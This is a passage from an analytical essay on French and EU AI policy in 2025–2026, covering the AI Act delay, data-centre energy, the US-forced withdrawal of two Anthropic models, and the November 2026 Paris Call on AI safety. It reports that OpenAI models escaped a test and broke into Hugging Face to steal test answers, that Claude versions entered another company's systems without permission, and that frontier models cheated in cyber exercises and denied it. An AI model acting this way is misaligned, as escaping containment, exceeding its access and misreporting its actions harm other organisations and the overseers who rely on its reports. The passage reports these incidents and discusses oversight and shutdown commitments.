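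The best test would have come in August 2026, when developers of high-risk systems were due to start meeting the law's requirements. But the Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). European leaders therefore gave way to the argument about competitiveness before the evidence could exist. The delay covers the rules on uses, the part of the law that France said it had wanted all along, but not the duties on general-purpose models that Mistral had opposed.

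Mensch kept up the pressure at a hearing on 12 May 2026 before an Assemblée nationale inquiry into France's digital dependence (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch*, 2026). He pointed to regulatory barriers inside Europe that hold back its ambitions, according to ElectronLibre. Macron sounded more like de Roucy-Rochegonde. He said in November that he would never set regulation against innovation, because people will not adopt AI properly without trust (Njeh). His view is reasonable, but it has no more data behind it than hers.

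### Electricity

Chappaz saw the stable, low-carbon electricity from France's nuclear plants as the country's great advantage in attracting data centres. Two weeks after the summit, Ifri published *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand* (2025), by de Roucy-Rochegonde and Adrien Buffard. They estimate that the whole information and communications sector uses 9% of the world's electricity, data centres 1 to 1.3%, and AI less than 0.2%. They expect AI's share of data centre demand to rise from 10% to around 20% by 2030, with very large sites gaining ground on smaller ones.

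This figure is AI's share of data centres' electricity use, so estimating AI's total use also requires a forecast for data centres as a whole. If data centres still used 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2030, AI would use about 0.25%. If their share doubled, AI would use about 0.5%.

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (April 2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, just under 3%. It attributed almost half of the increase to accelerated servers, which are used mostly for AI. That growth alone would make up about a quarter of all data centre demand in 2030, without counting the AI servers already running in 2024. The Ifri projection of 20% therefore looks too low on the agency's figures. Both forecasts predate the building plans of 2026.

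World percentages are also a poor guide to the load on a single country's grid. SoftBank's 5 gigawatts, running at full power all year, would use about 44 terawatt-hours. The French grid operator, RTE, counted record net exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, so France could supply the whole plan with about half of its surplus. The same servers would cause far higher emissions on a grid that burns coal and gas. But France's carbon advantage is smaller than it looks, because its exports replace some coal and gas power in neighbouring countries, and electricity used by a data centre in Hauts-de-France can't be exported.

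### DeepSeek and the case for using American technology

Two other Ifri papers from that spring are about whether Europe should try to match American spending. The first, *A "DeepSeek Moment"?* (2025), came out on 26 March. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had released an open model with results close to those of the best American ones, despite American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. The paper describes the model as a significant optimisation of existing techniques, less revolutionary than the press had claimed, and questions the company's figures. It still concludes that DeepSeek's success calls into question an economic model based only on the race for computing power, and that Europe can find its own path through open innovation.

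If DeepSeek's figures are doubtful, they are weak support for the idea that Europe can manage with much less computing. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique also thinks that Chinese laboratories very probably closed much of the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If so, catching up with less computing this way depends on access to the stronger models. American companies can restrict that access, and Anthropic built Fable 5 to limit itself automatically when a user seemed to be training a model on its answers. Macron did not take the paper's advice and kept asking for gigawatts of power.

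*European Startups and Generative AI*, published on 7 April 2025, starts from American dominance at every level of the industry: the models, the cloud services they run on, the channels companies sell them through, and even open source. It warns of long-term decline but rejects the "illusion of total technological independence". It argues that European companies should use the large American firms' resources while building up their own capacity to innovate.

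This makes economic sense. A start-up that waits for a European version of every component will lose to one that rents the best available today, and no European state could replace the whole chain within a few years. The weakness is that the paper covers mainly commercial dependence, while technological sovereignty also means that another state, or its companies, cannot cut a country off from technology it needs.

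### Nineteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Both models returned on 1 July. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher at Ifri, told Bloomberg that the decision made real "a risk that had been on everyone's mind outside of the US". She expected Mistral to gain in the long run as Europe's only large developer of AI models. Ifri reproduces her comment on its website.

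The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique wrote its note before access returned. It described the order as a "kill switch" aimed at non-Americans and gave two earlier, smaller examples. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an order from President Trump. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who has been under American sanctions since 2025, has lost access to American digital services. The council thought a long, general cut-off of ordinary services such as office software or cloud hosting was unlikely, but it saw a greater danger for the most capable models, which Washington now treats as strategic assets.

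The note is less convincing where the council, like Pajot two years earlier, suspects that talk of catastrophic risk helps a handful of companies justify their control of the technology and the revenue from it. In June, though, a government ordered two products off the market against their maker's commercial interest, which doesn't fit that suspicion, whatever the order's motives.

The start-up paper's advice still holds for technology that a company can replace or already has on its own machines, such as a downloaded open model. The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and a company that could switch to another model would have lost some quality and some working time. But a company that had built its product around Fable 5 with no substitute would have had nothing to sell. The advice does not hold where the American product is much better than any alternative. The council's example is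 Mythos, which was especially strong in cybersecurity, where being without the best model for even a few weeks could be serious.

This is why the council warned against leaving the models to others and concentrating on applications. It wanted France and Europe to do their own frontier research and to give it a share of public supercomputers such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany. It also asked for a European preference in public procurement and for rules that make it easier to change supplier. The largest figure in Macron's strategy was for data centres, but the council said that having them on French soil might help in bargaining with Washington and would not prevent another cut-off.

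The episode also makes France's defence of Mistral look more reasonable. De Roucy-Rochegonde may well be right about the motive, but a country that fears being cut off still has good reason to want at least one domestic supplier, even if a single company offers little protection. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy asked the economy minister, Roland Lescure, which sovereign solutions France could count on the next time a foreign power cut off access to AI (Assemblée nationale).

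On 2 December 2026, Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, chaired a meeting of political and business leaders in Paris (the Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026)). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, he said at its close that Europeans had "no other choice" than to accelerate, and eight large European groups promised to work together on AI projects. Macron also called for more public and private investment and warned companies against replacing junior employees with language models (Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026)).

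The most concrete result was close to what the council had asked for. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission had agreed to pool public computing power and private investment in a European research laboratory. It will work on frontier models, has over 1 billion euros in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. At the price Macron gave in November, a billion euros buys about a fiftieth of a gigawatt, so much depends on how much time on their public supercomputers the seven governments give it.

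## French AI diplomacy after the summit and the return of safety

In February 2025, the French hosts played down the dangers of the kind of model that the planned European laboratory will build. By the time governments announced the laboratory, Macron had put those dangers back at the centre of French diplomacy. The change came late, and there was little sign of it at the next AI summit.

### India, February 2026

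India, which had co-chaired the Paris meeting, hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Bouverot, still the French special envoy, spoke there on 20 February (transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*, 2026). She said that AI was "not a privilege of a few nations". She also said the rivalry between the United States and China had created an opening for "coalitions of the willing", and named France, India, Brazil, Japan, Germany and Canada.

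Her practical examples included an Indian hospital's smartphone app that checks coughs for early signs of tuberculosis, and a memorandum between French and Indian organisations on sharing health data across borders while protecting privacy. Current AI, the foundation France had launched in Paris, was introducing an open hardware translation tool with an Indian partner. France and India also co-chaired a working group on sustainable AI, which opened a competition for energy-saving ideas. The Paris initiatives had therefore continued through their first year, although much of the news in Delhi was about further launches.

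Safety came last in the speech, and Bouverot discussed it mainly in relation to children. She asked for stronger age checks and action against cyberbullying, and did not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Ifri also held a conference in March on technological partnerships with India.

### The summer's accidents and the Security Council

On 17 June, leaders at the G7 summit in Évian met the heads of AI laboratories. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) later presented that meeting as the start of the process that led to the Paris Call. If so, France had returned to AI safety before the accident that made it urgent. The meeting took place five days after Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models, so the leaders had more than one reason to want to meet the laboratories.

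In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged a few days later that its models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*).

In mid-September, Amodei called for slower development of the most powerful models. Altman and Musk supported him, but Loupia (2026), in *Les patrons de l'IA veulent ralentir la course*, pointed out that none of the three had explained how a slowdown would work. The White House refused, according to Hermann (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI et Elon Musk veulent ralentir sur l'IA*. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France did not sign the call, according to the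 headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Two days later, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why on 30 October in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in and a second series of accidents, in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered another company's systems without permission. Both companies had promised to secure their models better. Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that they pose a very real threat when they do. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

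So he called in Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Altman came to New York and the other two took part remotely. The Council had discussed AI in July 2023, when Britain held the presidency and a co-founder of Anthropic spoke, but this time chief executives had to face questions about particular accidents. The meeting also differed sharply from the summit at the Grand Palais, where banners had set science against science fiction.

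Barrot calls the meeting the first stage of an "irreversible" effort at regulation that will take time. Unlike an AI summit, the Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and the White House had rejected a slowdown nine days before the meeting. The Council was therefore a good place to pressure the companies publicly but was unlikely to produce rules.

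### Pajot's suspicion and CeSIA's alarm

A month after the Council met, Pajot (2026) gave a much more sceptical account of the same events in *L'IA hors de sa boîte*. He attributes the Hugging Face incident mainly to poor security settings at OpenAI, and accuses the company of shifting the blame onto agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). The incident and a highly public resignation at Anthropic had revived predictions of apocalypse, and the industry's largest companies were suddenly all asking for a pause and regulation. Pajot looks for the strategy behind this agreement and warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage.

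He is right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the models, the test and the barriers around it. A company that responds to its own failed precautions by talking about the nature of AI agents is changing the subject.

But poor settings only explain how the models could get out, not why they then broke into another company to cheat. The British AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises, and that some did not admit it when asked. Anthropic's accidents also suggest that poor settings are not the whole explanation. Even if they were, two of the world's leading laboratories would have made serious mistakes of this kind in one summer, which is itself a good argument for outside checks.

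The British finding comes from *Attachez vos ceintures*, a July newsletter by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, which saw the incident as a foretaste of much worse accidents and deliberate misuse. CeSIA compares AI with aviation. European rules require any single failure that could bring down a large aircraft to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and the regulator's own pilots take part in test flights. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the dangers, but they do their own assessments and set their own limits of acceptable risk. They can sell a frontier model in Europe without the third-party certificate required for a pressure cooker.

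The comparison with aviation supports independent evaluation but works badly for numerical risk estimates. Engineers know how an aircraft can fail and have decades of data on how often it does. Nobody can yet calculate the chance per hour that a model will break out of a test, so an inspector could examine a laboratory's precautions but could not certify a figure like aviation's. CeSIA also goes too far in saying that AI incidents happen every day because there is no outside evaluation. Many would happen anyway, because evaluators miss things and users misuse products that passed evaluation.

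Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, is an ally of Pajot. In June, he had denounced the "marketing of fear" by his American rivals, who in his view wanted regulation only to stop competitors from catching up (franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026)). Mensch has an interest too, which should count against his reassurances if his rivals' interests count against their warnings.

A company's interest in a rule is poor evidence about the risk itself. It is a reason to discount what the company's executives say, but it doesn't weaken the other evidence. Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI did, and its business depends on open models, which strict rules could hurt. The British institute, a public body, may gain in importance when AI looks dangerous, but it gains nothing from protecting OpenAI's market share.

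The journalist Rémi Noyon had a similar change of mind in September. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, Noyon (2026) sets out the familiar objections that definitions of superintelligence are vague and that talk of the end of the world distracts people from nearer problems. He then admits that, while joking with colleagues who share his scepticism, he began to doubt whether they could rule the danger out. He compares the dispute to one about climate change a decade ago, when critics accused those who predicted collapse of dramatizing. Less sweeping approaches prevailed, but the fear of catastrophe never quite died out and has come back as talk of tipping points, which he finds hard to dismiss completely.

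Interests matter much more for the content of a rule. A licence that only a large company can afford protects that company whether or not the danger is real. A duty to report accidents burdens the leaders at least as much as the newcomers, because they run the models most likely to have serious accidents. So it makes sense to look for capture in the texts that companies sign, and they signed one in Paris eighteen days after Pajot's briefing.

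### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron chaired a meeting on AI and security at the Élysée, which many participants joined by video. According to the Élysée, participants included the leaders of eight other countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom), the US Treasury Secretary, representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, and researchers such as Bengio. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

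The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Musk had backed a slowdown in September, but none of his companies is on the list. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, which can't be right if the American Treasury Secretary attended and the United States did not sign.

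The signatories make three main promises in the text, published as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026):

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a shared public repository.
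- Developers will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support outside evaluation, and have ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use".
- All of them will share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers secure channels and protection from retaliation.

The promise on shutdown is the most useful, because the Hugging Face accident began inside a company before any product was on sale. The other promises are weaker. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full on Government.nl, commits developers to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that dislikes an evaluator can use either phrase to refuse. On alerts, the signatories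 commit to early warning systems, but then only recognise the value of strengthening the existing arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

They set no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties. National authorities are to oversee compliance with the safety standards they have set or recognised, with help from independent evaluators, so authorities in a country without such standards have nothing to check. CeSIA told reporters that the text lacks teeth, which is a fair criticism. In July, the group had analysed the 1,534 submissions to the UN's dialogue on AI governance and reported that contributors, including those from industry, preferred binding instruments to voluntary ones. People who write to the UN about AI governance probably want more of it than most, but industry's preference still contrasts sharply with what ten companies were willing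 to sign.

The signatories also left out any collective slowdown, which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for eight weeks earlier. Governments may not have wanted one, or the executives may not have pressed for it. Either way, there is little sign here of the capture Pajot feared, as no clause requires a licence. The developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards but want to preserve "the benefits of open-weight development", and Mistral and Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI. The companies' influence shows, if anywhere, in phrases like "where appropriate", which let them all carry on as before.

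| | Paris declaration, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main subject | Access, inclusion and sustainability | Evaluation, accidents and control of frontier models |
| Countries | 58, with the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 on the Canadian list, 9 on the Dutch one |
| Companies | None | 10 on the Canadian list, 9 on the Dutch one |
| China | Signed | Did not sign |
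| United States | Refused | Attended, did not sign |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Political promises without penalties |

France accepted fewer signatories in exchange for a more specific subject. All 27 EU members signed the 2025 declaration, but only three signed the new text. India is missing even from the Élysée's list of participants. Of the six countries Bouverot had named as a coalition of the willing, only France and Canada are on the Canadian list. But the companies that build many of the strongest models made promises of their own in the new text, as they had in Seoul. Nobody had asked them to do so in the 2025 declaration.

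The legal force has barely changed. The Dutch government files the Call as a "diplomatic statement", and signatories face no penalty for ignoring it. The published French and Dutch versions list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. De Roucy-Rochegonde had made verification a central demand of her 2025 study, so its inclusion would be a small success for her argument.

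### Whether Britain signed

The official lists differ on whether Britain endorsed the statement. Canada's, published on 9 November, does not include it. The Dutch list, published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, for a total of nine countries, and drops Sakana AI from the companies. Those nine are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so someone in The Hague may have copied the attendance list. The three added countries could also have signed overnight, since the Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Stanciuc, writing on the evening of 10 November, still counted six countries.

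10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, thanked Macron, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The statement contains no mention of signing, but it came out about two hours before the Élysée posted the text, so the omission proves little. On this evidence, Britain took part and supported the aim, but its signature is unconfirmed.

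Whether Britain signed matters because it had complained in February 2025 that the declaration did too little on national security, and France was now offering a text almost entirely about that subject. If Britain signed, its earlier explanation looks sincere. If it again declined alongside the United States, the suspicion that London follows Washington grows stronger, although Burnham may simply have wanted to keep the subject for his own summit.

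Burnham's plans are close to the Paris Call. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use the G20 presidency to secure global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. Macron got neither country's support in November. Both belong to the G20, which gives Burnham a better starting point but also gives two more governments a chance to weaken the text. De Roucy-Rochegonde's term "summit diplomacy" fits this pattern, since each host writes a new document named after its own city and the promises overlap.

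### Ifri's signature

Ifri signed the Paris Call. The Canadian list has four civil society signatories: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and "Ifri (Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde)". The Call falls well short of the binding commitments de Roucy-Rochegonde had wanted. She may have signed it as a first step, but the signature does not show what she thinks of the wording.

Signing the Paris Call puts Ifri in an unusual position. Its studies present their authors' views, but here its own name is on a government initiative, next to those of the companies whose motives Pajot had questioned less than three weeks before. His criticism is compatible with the signature, since one can distrust OpenAI's reasons and still want it to accept outside tests. Ifri had also given both sides a hearing before, when its technology centre hosted Hinton and Mensch for a public conversation, announced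 as *AI and Systemic Risks*, on how to anticipate and manage the dangers. But readers of Ifri's future work on the Paris Call should know that the centre's director signed the call.

### Autonomous weapons

The Call contains no commitments on military AI, which the 2025 declaration had excluded in a footnote. The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states held a review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. After more than ten years of discussion, they had to decide whether to open negotiations on an international instrument. Ifri's editorial *Robots tueurs* (2026), published before the conference, examines the balance of power, the possible outcomes and France's room for manoeuvre.

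France has little room to maneuver in Geneva, because the convention's members decide by consensus and any one of them can block a mandate to negotiate. France could support talks elsewhere, for example through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. But the large military powers could then stay away, and France would have a treaty without the countries whose weapons worry it most. Macron accepted a similar trade-off in Paris, where he got a stronger text on frontier AI without the United States or China.
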